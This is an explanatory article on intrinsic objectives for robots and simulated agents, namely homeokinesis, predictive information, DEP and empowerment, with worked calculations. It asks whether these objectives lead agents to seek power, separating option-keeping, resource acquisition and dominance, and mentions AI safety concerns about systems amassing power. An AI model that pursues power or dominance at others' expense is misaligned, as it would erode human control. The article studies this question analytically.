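# Predicting what embodied agents do under simple intrinsic objectives

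## What it means to predict an agent that has no task

Some robots and simulated agents have no task. Their designers give them a general rule about their own sensors and actions, and whether they then crawl, balance or push boxes depends on how that rule interacts with their body and surroundings. Researchers in robotics and artificial life have worked on such rules since the late 1990s, partly to understand how animals explore and partly to control machines for which nobody can specify a good target. This work raises the questions of how much of the behaviour someone could have predicted from the rule, and whether such a rule leads an agent to seek power.

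Der (2008), in *Artificial Life from the Principle of Homeokinesis*, described a simulated dog that senses only its joint angles and has no camera or map. Its controller, the small neural network that turns sensor values into motor commands, started in a "do nothing" setting too weak to move the legs. Der put the dog inside three concentric square barriers, each higher than the one inside it, and let one learning rule change the controller at every time step. The legs began to move more or less at random, then in coordination. The dog soon got over the innermost barrier. It lingered at the next, moving its legs back and forth across it, and about an hour after the start it was climbing over the outermost. Nothing in the program refers to barriers or climbing, and the dog often turned back. A large weightless box on its back kept it from falling over. Der and Martius (2012) describe more such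 cases in their book *The Playful Machine*, including a robot snake that coils and jumps and humanoids that climb after falling into a pit.

### The sensorimotor loop

The dog's behaviour comes from a cycle called the sensorimotor loop. The sensors measure the joint angles, and the controller turns them into motor commands, which set a target angle for each joint. The motors push towards the targets while the body and the ground resist, and the sensors measure the resulting angles at the next step. A leg that swings freely reaches its target angle, but one that hits a barrier does not, and the difference between the target and actual angles is the only information the dog has about its surroundings. A second network, the self-model, predicts the next sensor values from the motor commands, so the program can also calculate the error in each prediction.

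Chen and Prokopenko (2024) describe the loop in general form in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*. The state of the world sets the sensor values, which update the agent's memory. The agent selects an action based on that memory, and the action and the current state of the world together produce the next state. The links from world to sensor and from action to world make up the agent's embodiment. Rewriting the controller doesn't change these links, which is one reason the same rule can produce different behaviour in different bodies.

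In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer would add a reward to the loop, such as points for every barrier crossed. The reward specifies the outcome, so anyone who reads it can roughly predict what a successful dog will do. An intrinsic objective is a quantity computed from an agent's own sensors, actions and model, without reference to a task. A program adjusts the agent's behaviour to raise or lower that quantity. One attraction is that the same formula applies to a dog, a snake or a wheeled robot. Another, given by Der, Steinmetz and Pasemann (1999) in *Homeokinesis*, is that the specific goals that supervised and reinforcement learning need are usually unavailable or hard to find.

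The designer still makes choices, and the choice of which variables count as the outcome matters a great deal. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, illustrate this sensor choice with a book. Turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right are the same action if the outcome is the page that lies open, but different actions if the outcome includes the sight and feel of the moving hand. An agent's objective can therefore change even when its body, its world and the formula stay the same.

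### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Two of the three main intrinsic objectives come from information theory, the mathematics that Claude Shannon developed for communication over noisy lines. Stating them requires three quantities.

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is, in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits because guessing heads is usually right, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

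Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is written I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. Suppose a switch controls a lamp through bad wiring, so that the lamp does the wrong thing one time in ten. If the switch is up half the time and down half the time, the lamp is lit half the time, and its entropy is 1 bit. Knowing the switch's position leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the switch is up nine times in ten, the lamp is lit 82 per cent of the time, its entropy falls to 0.68 bits, and the mutual information is only 0.21 bits. If the switch never moves, the mutual information is zero.

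Channel capacity, C = max I(X;Y), is the largest mutual information between input X and output Y over all distributions of X. For the faulty switch it is 0.53 bits, reached by using both positions equally often. Capacity depends only on the wiring, so it stays the same when nobody touches the switch. If the wiring is reliable, capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes, so two outcomes give 1 bit, four give 2 bits and eight give 3. Mutual information is symmetric, in that observing the lamp reveals as much about the switch as observing the switch reveals about the lamp, so it cannot show which one causes the other. Capacity assumes that someone can set the input at will, so *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) treats it as a causal quantity.

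### Three families of objective

Homeokinesis is the oldest of the three. Der and colleagues introduced it in a preprint of February 1999, and the name plays on homeostasis, the upkeep of a steady internal state such as body temperature. Their robot has an adaptive model of its own behaviour, and the mismatch between what the model predicts and what happens drives the learning of both model and controller. Good prediction alone is a poor objective, because a robot that lies still is perfectly predictable. Der, in an undated page also called *Homeokinesis*, reports that a robot with a forward-predicting model became active only when it was given an external drive for activity. The remedy was a model that runs backwards in time, which amplifies small fluctuations. In the later form that moved the dog, the rule makes the robot as sensitive to its sensors as it can be while the model still predicts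 what happens. The time-loop error, which is the prediction error projected back through the loop, combines both demands, and the program lowers it at every step.

Predictive information expresses a similar idea in Shannon's terms. *Predictive information and explorative behavior of autonomous robots* (Ay, Bertschinger, Der and colleagues, 2008) proposed the mutual information between past and future sensor values as an objective for robots, using a two-wheeled machine in a rectangular arena with obstacles. This quantity is high when the sensor values vary widely but can still be predicted from their past. It is zero for a robot at rest, whose sensor values don't vary, and for pure noise. *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (Martius, Der and Ay, 2013) adapted the measure to robots whose behaviour keeps changing and so has no stable statistics. This version,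 time-local predictive information (TiPI), covers only a short recent window. A later relative, differential extrinsic plasticity (DEP), has no explicit objective. *A novel plasticity rule can explain the development of sensorimotor intelligence* (Der and Martius, 2015) defines it as a rule that strengthens connections according to correlated rates of change in the sensors.

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in two 2005 papers, is the channel capacity from an agent's possible actions to its later sensor values. An agent has no empowerment if its hundred actions all lead to the same reading, and 1 bit if it can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable readings. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv summarize the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." *Empowerment*, a later survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), gives the example that most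 people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open and have not compared their possible lives with and without one. Empowerment concerns what could happen. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (October 2026) calls this property of the situation potential empowerment, and uses effective empowerment for a quantity that also depends on the controls the agent has.

### Adjusting and looking ahead

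The three families have much in common. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) finds that many accounts of intrinsic motivation, including empowerment, combine variety and control. But the families differ in how they use time, and arguments about power-seeking depend on that difference.

Homeokinesis, TiPI and DEP adjust a controller from moment to moment, using the latest sensor values to make a small change to its connections at each step. In Der's dog the connections change about as fast as the legs move, so the learning is part of the movement. The controller in *Self-organized control for musculoskeletal robots* (2016) is an extreme case, with no goal or target signal. It adds each new sensor reading to a stack of recent ones and computes its connections from the stack. The name "predictive information" can mislead, because the future in its one-step form is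 just the next sensor reading, and no part of the procedure examines the places a robot might go and picks one.

Empowerment looks ahead: scoring a state requires predicting where each possible sequence of actions would lead over some number of steps, called the horizon. The agent then takes the action that leads, on average, to the best-scoring next state. Chen and Prokopenko stress that the agent does not go on to perform the actions that gave the state its score. Klyubin and colleagues compare the idea to mobility in the board game Othello, where a player who seeks mobility counts the moves that will be open next turn but will play only one of them. The agent is also not curious. Salge and colleagues note that empowerment picks out preferred states once the local dynamics are known, and that an agent with a high score may stay where it is even if it has little information about the rest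 of the world.

Whether an agent looks ahead depends on how the empowerment score is used. A researcher can compute the score from outside and breed agents that score well, and Klyubin and colleagues point out that these agents need not know anything about empowerment. But an agent that chooses its actions by the score can go to a place because more is reachable from there. A homeokinetic robot may end up in the same place, but its rule doesn't involve comparing that place with any other.

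### Levels of prediction

"Could anyone have predicted this?" has at least three answers, depending on how much detail the prediction has to contain.

At the coarsest level, we predict only the general regime, meaning whether the robot will be still, active in some orderly way, or chaotic. In *Kick control*, Sándor, Nowak and colleagues (2018) match these regimes to objects from dynamical systems theory. A fixed point, a state the loop does not leave once it gets there, corresponds to a robot that does not move. A limit cycle, a course that repeats, corresponds to directed locomotion, and a chaotic attractor to irregular locomotion. Forecasts at this level can be made directly from an objective. For example, Martius and colleagues write in their introduction that they expect a robot that maximises predictive information to behave in varied ways without becoming chaotic or purely random.

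The next thing to predict is the kind of behaviour, such as balancing, rolling or building, and the last is the particular course a run takes. For the dog, forecasting the regime means predicting that it will leave its resting state and become active without thrashing about. Forecasting the kind of behaviour means predicting that it will work its legs against the barriers and sometimes get across. Forecasting the course means predicting the minute at which its left hind leg goes over. Der does not claim to predict the course. He calls the behaviours "contingent", meaning that the same scenario can unfold very differently, and argues only that close contact with a barrier makes a crossing more probable.

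The motion can vary from run to run without any randomness. Both the DEP rule and the simulated physics are fully deterministic, yet Der and Martius find that the motion depends on the initial kick, on two parameters and on how the body interacts with its environment. An exact copy of the simulation would reproduce the run, but that doesn't help predict the motion of a robot whose starting position is known only roughly.

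A forecast made before the run also differs from an explanation given after it. When Der and Martius dropped a simulated humanoid on the floor, it ended up crawling, mainly forwards. They write that it seems to an onlooker to be following a purpose. They explain the direction by the body's geometry, since the lower legs make it harder to move backwards on hands and knees. This may well be right, but they proposed it after seeing the behaviour, so it only had to fit an outcome they already knew. The same reasoning becomes a forecast when someone applies it to a body that has not yet been tested, for example by predicting that a robot with identical front and back will show no preference for either direction.

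What the forecaster knew also matters. A person who has watched ten dogs climb out will expect the eleventh to do so, without considering the objective. Forecasting from the rule alone is harder than forecasting from the rule and the body together, and both are harder than forecasting from earlier runs. In 2008, theory could explain only limited cases anyway. Der wrote that analysis had found fixed points and self-tuning limit cycles in small systems, but that these did not satisfactorily explain the dogs, snakes and humanoids, in which body and learning rule form one system of several hundred dimensions.

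### Three senses of power-seeking

Empowerment has been linked to power since Klyubin and colleagues introduced it with examples of animals that strive for domination, people and states that strive for money and control, and Othello players who want more moves. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) lists accumulating money and leading a gang alongside staying healthy and keeping up one's blood sugar. The examples are deliberately broad because the aim was to find a single measure behind many drives. This breadth makes it harder to judge whether an agent is dangerous, because a healthy person and a gang leader both have options, but only the gang leader has them at the expense of others.

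Option-keeping means moving to, or staying in, states from which many outcomes remain reachable. An agent in a maze can keep its options by standing at a junction and avoiding the dead ends, without touching anything. Resource acquisition means gathering or altering things in the world so that more outcomes become reachable. The corkscrew is a resource, and so is a box that an agent can push to different places. Dominance means raising one's control by lowering another agent's.

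The borderline cases fall between the last two, resource acquisition and dominance. An agent that takes the only box in a room leaves its neighbour with fewer options. If the agent gains from having the box, and would have gained just as much without a neighbour there, this is resource acquisition with a harmful side effect. If the gain depends on the neighbour's loss, it is dominance. An imbalance between agents is not enough to show dominance. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) studies two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon and describes states in which one agent "dominates", having much more control than the other. Calling this dominance in the stricter sense would require showing that the stronger pendulum would have had less control if the weaker one had kept its own.

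In all three senses, power is influence over outcomes, whether or not anyone cares about those outcomes. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) contrasts this with the ability to attain whatever goal one might hold. A control panel with a thousand working switches, none connected to anything its user wants, gives its user plenty of empowerment but hardly any power of the second kind. The paper is motivated by two AI safety worries, that capable systems will amass power and that people will gradually lose it. POWER, a measure that Alexander Turner and co-authors built from the rewards an optimal agent could collect, differs from both notions. A proof or experimental result about one of these quantities need not hold for the others.

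## Theory: what homeokinesis and predictive information should produce

Homeokinesis, TiPI and DEP all change the feedback in the sensorimotor loop, so much of what they should produce depends on the loop gain. The loop gain is the factor by which a small change in the sensor values grows or shrinks after one trip through controller, motors, body and world. If it is below 1, disturbances die out and the robot comes to rest, and if it is above 1, they grow until something stops them, usually the limited range of the motors. Homeokinesis and TiPI both push the gain of a resting robot above 1, although they are derived from quite different ideas.

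### From prediction error to time-loop error

*A Sensor-Based Learning Algorithm for the Self-Organization of Robot Behavior* (2009) sets out the homeokinetic rule in a compact form. The controller turns a list of sensor values x into motor commands y = tanh(Cx + h). Here C is a table of connection strengths and h holds one bias per motor. The function tanh is almost a straight line near zero and flattens out at +1 and −1, so no command can exceed the motor's range. A forward model, the "self-model" of Der's dog, then predicts the next sensor values as Ay, where A is another table of numbers. The values that actually arrive are

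xₜ₊₁ = Ayₜ + ξₜ₊₁,

and ξ is the prediction error. The program corrects A at every step in the direction that shrinks ξ. Such a simple model cannot describe a whole environment, but it relearns fast enough to stay roughly right about the robot's present situation.

The controller and model together give the loop function ψ(x) = A tanh(Cx + h), which predicts the next sensor values directly from the current ones. Its Jacobian, L, describes how much each predicted value changes when one current value changes slightly. For a robot with one sensor and one motor, L is a single number, the loop gain AC(1 − y²). The factor 1 − y² is the slope of tanh. It equals 1 when the motor is idle and approaches 0 as the command nears its limit (saturation).

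A robot controlled only to make its sensor readings predictable tends to stay still. Suppose each step adds a fresh error of variance σ², and an error made now returns at the next step multiplied by the loop gain L. A forecast two steps ahead is then wrong by ξₜ₊₂ + Lξₜ₊₁, which has variance σ²(1 + L²). This variance is smallest at L = 0, when the controller ignores its sensors. Der and Martius (2011), in *A General Approach to Self-Organization*, likewise conclude that a homeostatic controller, which minimises the future effects of disturbances, has no drive of its own to explore. *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity* (Le Goff, Smith and Hart, 2026), which uses homeokinetic controllers to try out evolved robot bodies, describes the opposite extreme, in which a robot that maximises only sensitivity behaves chaotically.

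Homeokinesis measures the same error at the other end of the step. Once xₜ₊₁ has arrived, the program works out which earlier reading, x̂ₜ, would have led the model to predict it exactly. The difference v = x̂ₜ − xₜ is the error projected back through the loop, and its squared length is the time-loop error E. For small errors, ψ(xₜ + v) is approximately ψ(xₜ) + Lv. Setting this equal to the reading that arrived, ψ(xₜ) + ξ, gives Lv = ξ. Hence v = L⁻¹ξ and

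E = vᵀv = ξᵀ(LLᵀ)⁻¹ξ.

With one sensor, this is E = ξ²/L². Suppose the sensor reads 0.20 in a loop with gain L = 0.5. The model predicts 0.10, but the next reading is 0.15, so the error ξ is 0.05. The prediction would have been right if the earlier reading had been 0.30, so v, the change needed in that reading, is 0.10 and E is 0.01. With a gain of 2, the model predicts 0.40. If the next reading is 0.45, ξ is again 0.05, but an earlier reading of 0.225 would have made the prediction right, so E is about 0.0006. The time-loop error is sixteen times smaller in the more sensitive loop, even though the forward error is the same.

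With several sensors, the inverse matrix has this effect separately for each combination of sensor values. Suppose the loop doubles changes in one combination and halves changes in another. An error of 0.1 in each adds 0.0025 to E through the strong combination and 0.04 through the weak one, so strengthening the weak one lowers E fastest. This is why Der expects coordination between joints that have no direct connection. The rule makes each motor sensitive to all the sensors, which is easiest when the sensor values vary together.

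The program lowers E by gradient descent, changing C and h a little at each step in the direction that reduces E fastest. Smith, Dharmadi and colleagues (2020), in *The DIAMOND Model*, set out the division of labour: the forward error trains the model, while the time-loop error trains the controller. They add that the ratio of the two learning rates is critical for the robot's behaviour. With one sensor, one motor and A = 1, the controller's rule works out as

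ΔC = εk(1/(2C) − xy), Δh = −εky, with k = 4ξ²/L²,

where ε is the learning rate. The term 1/(2C) strengthens the connection. The term −xy weakens it when sensor and motor are both far from zero in the same direction, which keeps the neuron away from saturation.

The prediction error appears in this rule only as a multiplier, inside k. While the model predicts well, C and h hardly change and the robot keeps doing what it is doing. If the error were zero, they would not change at all. A collision with a wall produces a large error, which changes the controller abruptly. The predictability objective therefore acts mainly by letting smooth behaviour last longer than rough behaviour.

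### Predictive information over a short window

Written for the past and future of a sensor stream, the formula for mutual information gives the predictive information:

I = H(future) − H(future | past).

A stuck sensor scores 0 − 0 = 0 bits. A sensor whose reading is set by a fair coin flip at each step scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits, because past readings don't reduce the uncertainty about the next one. A sensor that alternates strictly between two values scores 1 bit, and one that cycles through four values scores 2. A two-valued sensor that repeats its last value nine times in ten scores 0.53 bits, the same as the badly wired switch and lamp. Changing a sensor's units doesn't change its score, which is useful for a robot that measures both angles and lengths.

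Martius and colleagues had to simplify this quantity in two ways to use it while a robot moves. First, they counted only the information shared by one sensor reading and the next. This is exact when the latest reading contains everything in the past that bears on the future, and they used it as the definition in other cases too. Second, for the short window of TiPI, they fixed the sensor values at the window's start, τ steps back, and considered only what could follow from those values.

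Imagine restarting the robot many times from the same sensor values, with fresh noise each time. Without noise, every run would follow the same course. With noise, each run departs from that course by a deviation δx, which for small noise obeys

δxₜ = Lδxₜ₋₁ + ξₜ.

Each deviation is the last one passed through the loop, plus a new error. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), so is the deviation, and its entropy depends only on its covariance matrix Σ, the table of how widely the deviations spread and how they vary together. The entropy is ½ ln|Σ| plus a constant, where |Σ| is the determinant of the matrix and measures the size of the cloud of outcomes. Once the previous reading is known, only the newest noise remains uncertain. With D as the covariance matrix of that noise, the remaining entropy is ½ ln|D| plus the same constant. Subtracting gives

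TiPI = ½ ln|Σ| − ½ ln|D|.

With a window of one step, Σ equals D and TiPI is zero. With two steps, Σ = D + LDLᵀ. For a single sensor this is σ²(1 + L²), the noise cancels, and

TiPI = ½ ln(1 + L²).

The factor 1 + L² also appeared in the two-step forecast. A controller built for good forecasts minimizes this factor, while one that climbs TiPI increases it. This is consistent with TiPI's reputation as a measure of predictability because TiPI measures prediction from the previous reading rather than from the start of the window. A disturbance in a sensitive loop cannot be foreseen at the start of the window, but once it has happened, it clearly affects the next reading.

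For a controller with many sensors and motors, following the gradient of TiPI over a two-step window gives

ΔCᵢⱼ = ε(δμᵢδxⱼ − γᵢyᵢxⱼ), Δhᵢ = −εγᵢyᵢ.

Here δxⱼ is the deviation in sensor j at the previous step. To get δμᵢ, the program takes the latest deviation, rescales it by Σ⁻¹ and traces it back through the model to motor i. The connection from sensor j to motor i therefore grows when a deviation in j preceded one that motor i could have caused. The factor γᵢ = 2(Cδx)ᵢδμᵢ is usually positive, so the term −γᵢyᵢxⱼ weakens connections that are driving motor i towards its limit. Together, the two terms bring each motor into the range where it responds most strongly to changes in the sensors.

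Martius and colleagues describe this rule as a rough approximation of TiPI because they replaced averages over many runs with single observed values and often used large learning rates. They also left D out of the gradient, arguing that simple controllers tend to produce predictable motion anyway. This matters for forecasting because, if a body becomes harder to predict when it thrashes about, no term in the rule directly penalizes the thrashing, and the motor limits have to restrain it.

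### One neuron with numbers

The smallest loop has one sensor and one motor, and a world that returns the motor command plus a little noise:

xₜ₊₁ = tanh(Cxₜ + h) + ξₜ₊₁.

Its gain is L = C(1 − y²). Differentiating ½ ln(1 + L²) with the current sensor value held fixed gives

ΔC = εγ(1/(2C) − xy), Δh = −εγy, with γ = 2L²/(1 + L²).

This is the homeokinetic rule with γ in place of k, as Martius and colleagues point out. The agreement holds for one dimension, where the two rules differ only in the speed of learning. Because k depends on the size of the prediction error and γ does not, the TiPI rule keeps changing the neuron even when the noise shrinks to nothing.

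The neuron starts at rest, with x, y and h at zero and C = 0.5. The gain equals C, and TiPI is 0.16 bits. The rule reduces to ΔC = εC/(1 + C²), which is always positive here, so C grows. With a learning rate ε of 0.001, C takes about 1,070 steps to reach 1, where TiPI is 0.5 bits. C grows fastest at this value, and nothing in the objective makes it stop there.

When C exceeds 1, the neuron can no longer stay at rest. At C = 1.1, a disturbance of 0.01 becomes 0.011, then 0.0121, and keeps growing by almost a tenth per step until tanh begins to flatten. The neuron then settles at about +0.50 or −0.50, where its gain is only 0.82 because the curve is flatter there. As C rises further, the settled value moves outwards, xy increases and 1/(2C) falls. With the bias held at zero, xy and 1/(2C) balance when C is about 1.19 and x is about ±0.65. In the simulation by Martius and colleagues, where the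 bias also changes, C rises and then oscillates around an average of about 1.2.

At the balance point, C = 1.19, the neuron has a gain of 0.69 and a TiPI of 0.28 bits. This is well below the 0.5 bits it would have at C = 1, so the rule does not maximise its own objective. The gradient overshoots because it gives the best change for the current sensor value without accounting for how that change will move the value. Even for one neuron, then, following the rule step by step gives a better forecast than assuming that the robot will maximise its predictive information.

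Updating the bias changes the outcome again, because when y is positive, Δh = −εγy lowers the bias and pulls the neuron back towards zero, where it is more sensitive. The table shows a neuron with C fixed at 1.2, assuming that the bias changes slowly enough for the neuron to settle at each stage.

| Bias h | Settled sensor value | Loop gain L | TiPI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
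| −0.03 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| −0.056 (the positive state is about to vanish) | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| −0.056 (after the jump) | −0.73 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

At a learning rate of 0.001, the bias takes roughly 130 steps to go from zero to the edge. The positive state then disappears and the neuron jumps to the negative one. Because y is now negative, the bias rises, and the neuron jumps back once the bias passes about +0.056. The neuron switches up and down at different bias values, a lag that physicists call hysteresis. When Martius and colleagues ran the neuron with C fixed at 1.2, TiPI climbed steadily between jumps and dropped back at each one, as in the table.

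When both C and h can change, the noise-free neuron has no fixed point except at C = 0, where the loop is cut. The bias h stops changing only when y is zero, and then C grows. Even the fixed point at C = 0 is unstable, because any small positive C will grow. In this case, at least, the equations do predict that the robot will not stay still.

### What should show up in a robot

A bifurcation is a point at which a small change in a parameter alters the set of states a system can settle into. In the one-neuron loop this happens at C = 1, where one resting state gives way to two. A robot under either rule should therefore work near such a point, active but still open to outside influence. This is why its behaviour is compared to "criticality", the physicists' term for a state poised between order and disorder. Chen and Prokopenko warn against assuming the connection in general, because objectives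 such as predictive information sometimes produce critical behaviour in groups of interacting units but are not guaranteed to.

The theory also predicts spontaneous symmetry breaking, in which a system with no built-in preference has to take one of several equivalent options. When h = 0, reversing every sign leaves the neuron's equation unchanged, so +0.66 and −0.66 are equally good states, and some early disturbance determines which one the neuron ends up in. Der extends this argument to whole bodies. The learning rule preserves the symmetries of the physical system, so if the controller starts without a bias and the noise is even, motion can begin only by breaking one of those symmetries. For example, a left-right symmetric body has a matching right turn for every left turn. Der adds that a dog-like body whose motion is physically possible in reverse should tend to swing its legs collectively.

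In *Behavior as broken symmetry in embodied self-organizing robots*, Der and Martius ask whether a robot will be completely unpredictable if nobody specifies anything from outside. The symmetries partly answer this worry because they allow someone to list families of possible motions in advance, even if the choice within a family depends on a disturbance too small to measure.

Whether the robot also keeps switching between states depends on the length of the window. The neuron's two states are like two hollows, with the neuron as a ball in one of them. Noise occasionally knocks the ball into the other hollow, and the average wait grows exponentially with the depth of the hollow it is in. A window much longer than this wait covers visits to both hollows. TiPI is then highest when they are equally deep, so the bias settles at zero. A short window covers only the hollow that the ball is in now.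 Following the gradient makes that hollow shallower until it disappears and the ball moves to the other one, where the process repeats, so the switching continues indefinitely.

With two sensors and two motors, the loop can also oscillate. Suppose each step rotates the pair of sensor values through an angle θ and multiplies their size by r. If θ is 36 degrees, the robot repeats a cycle every ten steps. If both sensors have the same noise, LLᵀ is r² times the identity matrix and TiPI is ln(1 + r²), which does not depend on θ. To this approximation, the objective favours a strong oscillation but no particular frequency, so the frequency is free to drift. *Symmetries, Resonances, and Second Order Hysteresis* (Der and Martius, 2011) describes homeokinetic systems that sweep through a range of frequencies and resonate with oscillations already latent in the body.

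*Information-driven self-organization* (2011) reports the corresponding result for predictive information in linear systems. In a two-dimensional system designed to mimic a body with a latent rhythm of locomotion, maximising predictive information selected and amplified that rhythm. The behaviour of a body with a strong rhythm of its own should therefore be easier to predict, because an engineer can measure that rhythm before connecting the controller.

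### How DEP departs from the other two

DEP comes instead from the learning rules of neuroscience. Donald Hebb's rule strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together, so C changes in proportion to yx. In a robot this usually produces a fixed posture, because many postures reproduce themselves. A differential version replaces y and x with their rates of change, ẏ and ẋ. It responds to movement, but once the motors stop, ẏ is zero and the rule cannot start new movement. *DEP-RL* (2022) adds that this version uses only the current moment, so it does not connect an action to its consequences.

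Der and Martius replaced ẏ with an estimate of the motor change taken from what the sensors did next:

τĊᵢⱼ = ỹᵢẋⱼ − Cᵢⱼ, with ỹ = Mẋ′.

Here x′ is the set of sensor values a moment later, and M is an inverse model, which infers the change in motor commands that would account for a change in the sensors. In the simplest robots, M pairs each sensor with its own motor. The term −Cᵢⱼ makes old connections fade over a time τ. Der and Martius summarise the rule as "chaining together what changes together".

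Suppose someone pushes a resting arm upwards. The motor is inactive, so the differential Hebbian rule leaves the connection unchanged. Under DEP, the joint sensor's reading rises at one moment and is still rising at the next. The inverse model maps the later rise to an upward motor command, so the product ỹẋ is positive and the connection grows. The controller then starts pushing the arm in the direction it was already moving. The world's response determines the next command, which shapes the world's next response. *Self-Organized Behavior Generation for Musculoskeletal Robots* calls this mechanism self-amplification.

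The amplification is strong because the program normalises C at each update, rescaling it to a size κ that the designer chooses. Even a faint correlation therefore produces full-strength connections, so a small kick at the start can set the pattern for much of what follows. If κ is well below 1, the robot returns to rest, and if it is large, the motion becomes fully chaotic. The rules of homeokinesis and TiPI bring the gain into the active range by themselves, whereas with DEP the designer largely chooses the regime through κ. Within a given regime, τ affects how long the robot stays with one pattern.

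Der and Martius show in two dimensions why oscillation should be common under DEP. Suppose the sensor values already rotate steadily, with an angle θ between x and x′. Averaged over a full cycle, the product of ẋ′ and ẋ is proportional to the rotation matrix for θ, so the rule builds a controller that reproduces the rotation, provided κ has the right value. This works for any θ, so many rhythms can sustain themselves, and the rule does not select among them. *DEP-RL* notes, drawing on earlier work, that even low-dimensional systems can converge to several stationary behaviours. *Self-organized control for musculoskeletal robots* predicts that a robot with more joints will go through a long series of oscillations before it finds one that sustains itself, and that in some cases it never will.

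Some details of the program affect the kind of behaviour in foreseeable ways. Normalising each motor neuron separately makes all the motors take part in the movement, whereas rescaling the whole matrix at once can leave the other joints idle after a few have started moving. An optional rule for the bias, which pushes neurons away from saturation much as in the one-neuron example, favours periodic motion. The designer can also set entries of M by hand so that certain joints tend to move in step or in opposition, in which case part of the behaviour comes from the designer even though the robot still has no task.

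### How far the theory reaches

The theory makes fairly firm forecasts about the general regime. A homeokinetic robot with some noise in its sensors should leave its resting state, and so should one that follows the TiPI rule from any working connection. Their motors should spend little time at their limits. A DEP robot should do the same if κ is in the right range and something disturbs it at the start. Without a disturbance, it will stay at rest indefinitely.

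Forecasting the kind of behaviour also requires knowledge of the body. Its symmetries show which motions come in equivalent sets, and its natural rhythms show which oscillations the loop is likely to amplify. Forecasts also need details of the program that the objective's name doesn't specify, including the learning rates, the window length and the form of the model. Der and colleagues report that models of different structural complexity lead to different modes of behaviour. Two robots with the same body and nominally the same intrinsic objective could therefore behave differently because one has a richer model.

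The calculations are also less reliable for the more interesting robot behavior, because they assume small Gaussian errors and a loop that is nearly linear over a step or two. A foot striking the ground violates both assumptions, since the error is large and the body responds differently before and after contact. For a new four-legged machine with matching left and right legs, an engineer could reasonably predict that the legs will move rhythmically and that any lopsided gait has a mirror image. Which gait appears first and how long it lasts will depend on the noise and what the legs have recently touched.

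## Theory: what empowerment should produce

Empowerment gives every state a score, and the agent moves toward states with higher scores. Calculating the scores for a particular world therefore lets us predict where the agent is likely to go, whereas the theory of homeokinesis and predictive information lets us predict how a robot will move.

### Counting outcomes

Klyubin and colleagues define n-step empowerment for an agent that commits to a sequence of n actions and reads its sensors once, at the end. Write Aⁿ for the sequence and S′ for the final reading. The empowerment of a state s is the channel capacity from one to the other,

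E(s) = max I(Aⁿ; S′ | s),

where the maximum runs over every way of dividing probability among the sequences.

In a deterministic world, the sequence fixes the final reading, so the mutual information is simply the entropy of that reading. It is largest when the agent picks one sequence for each reachable outcome and uses these sequences equally often. As Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, show with this argument, which they adapt from Salge and colleagues, the score is the same logarithm as for a reliable switch:

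E(s) = log₂(number of outcomes reachable in n steps).

Suppose an agent on a square grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay where it is, and its sensor reports its position. In the open it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. With a horizon of 5 it has 3,125 action sequences but only 61 destinations, which form a diamond around it, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. Beside a long straight wall it loses the 25 cells behind the wall, leaving 36 cells, or 5.17 bits. In a corner it can reach only 21 cells, or 4.39 bits.

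One step away from the wall, the agent can reach 45 cells instead of 36. Further steps raise the count to 52, 57, 60 and finally 61. An agent that always moves to the best-scoring neighbouring cell will therefore leave the wall, which stops affecting its score once the agent is five cells away. In a corner, the two moves along the walls have equal scores. The calculation predicts that the agent will leave the corner, but its first move depends on how the program breaks ties.

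This forecast depends on the agent having the option to stay put. An agent that has to move at every step can reach only cells at an odd distance after five steps, and in the open there are 36 of these. Beside a straight wall, it can stay put by pushing against the wall, which lets it reach cells at even distances too. The count is again 36, so the wall doesn't reduce the number of cells it can reach, although a corner reduces it to 21. Two grid worlds that look the same can therefore lead to different forecasts if only one has a "do nothing" action.

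### Noisy and continuous worlds

Counting fails when actions have uncertain results, because two sequences may lead to overlapping sets of outcomes. A program then has to search for the best probabilities. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard method for calculating channel capacity. It works as follows:

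1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. For each sequence, calculate d, the number of bits by which its outcomes diverge from the average outcomes of all the sequences.
3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average of d, which is the estimate of empowerment, stops changing.

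Jung and colleagues describe an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If all actions are equally likely, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always the same. In the first pass of the algorithm, the last action has d = log₂ 100, so its weight goes from 0.01 to 1. The other 99 have a d close to zero, and their combined weight goes from 0.99 to 1. After rescaling, the last action has half the probability and the other 99 share the rest. The estimate is then 1 bit, which is correct for an agent with two distinguishable options.

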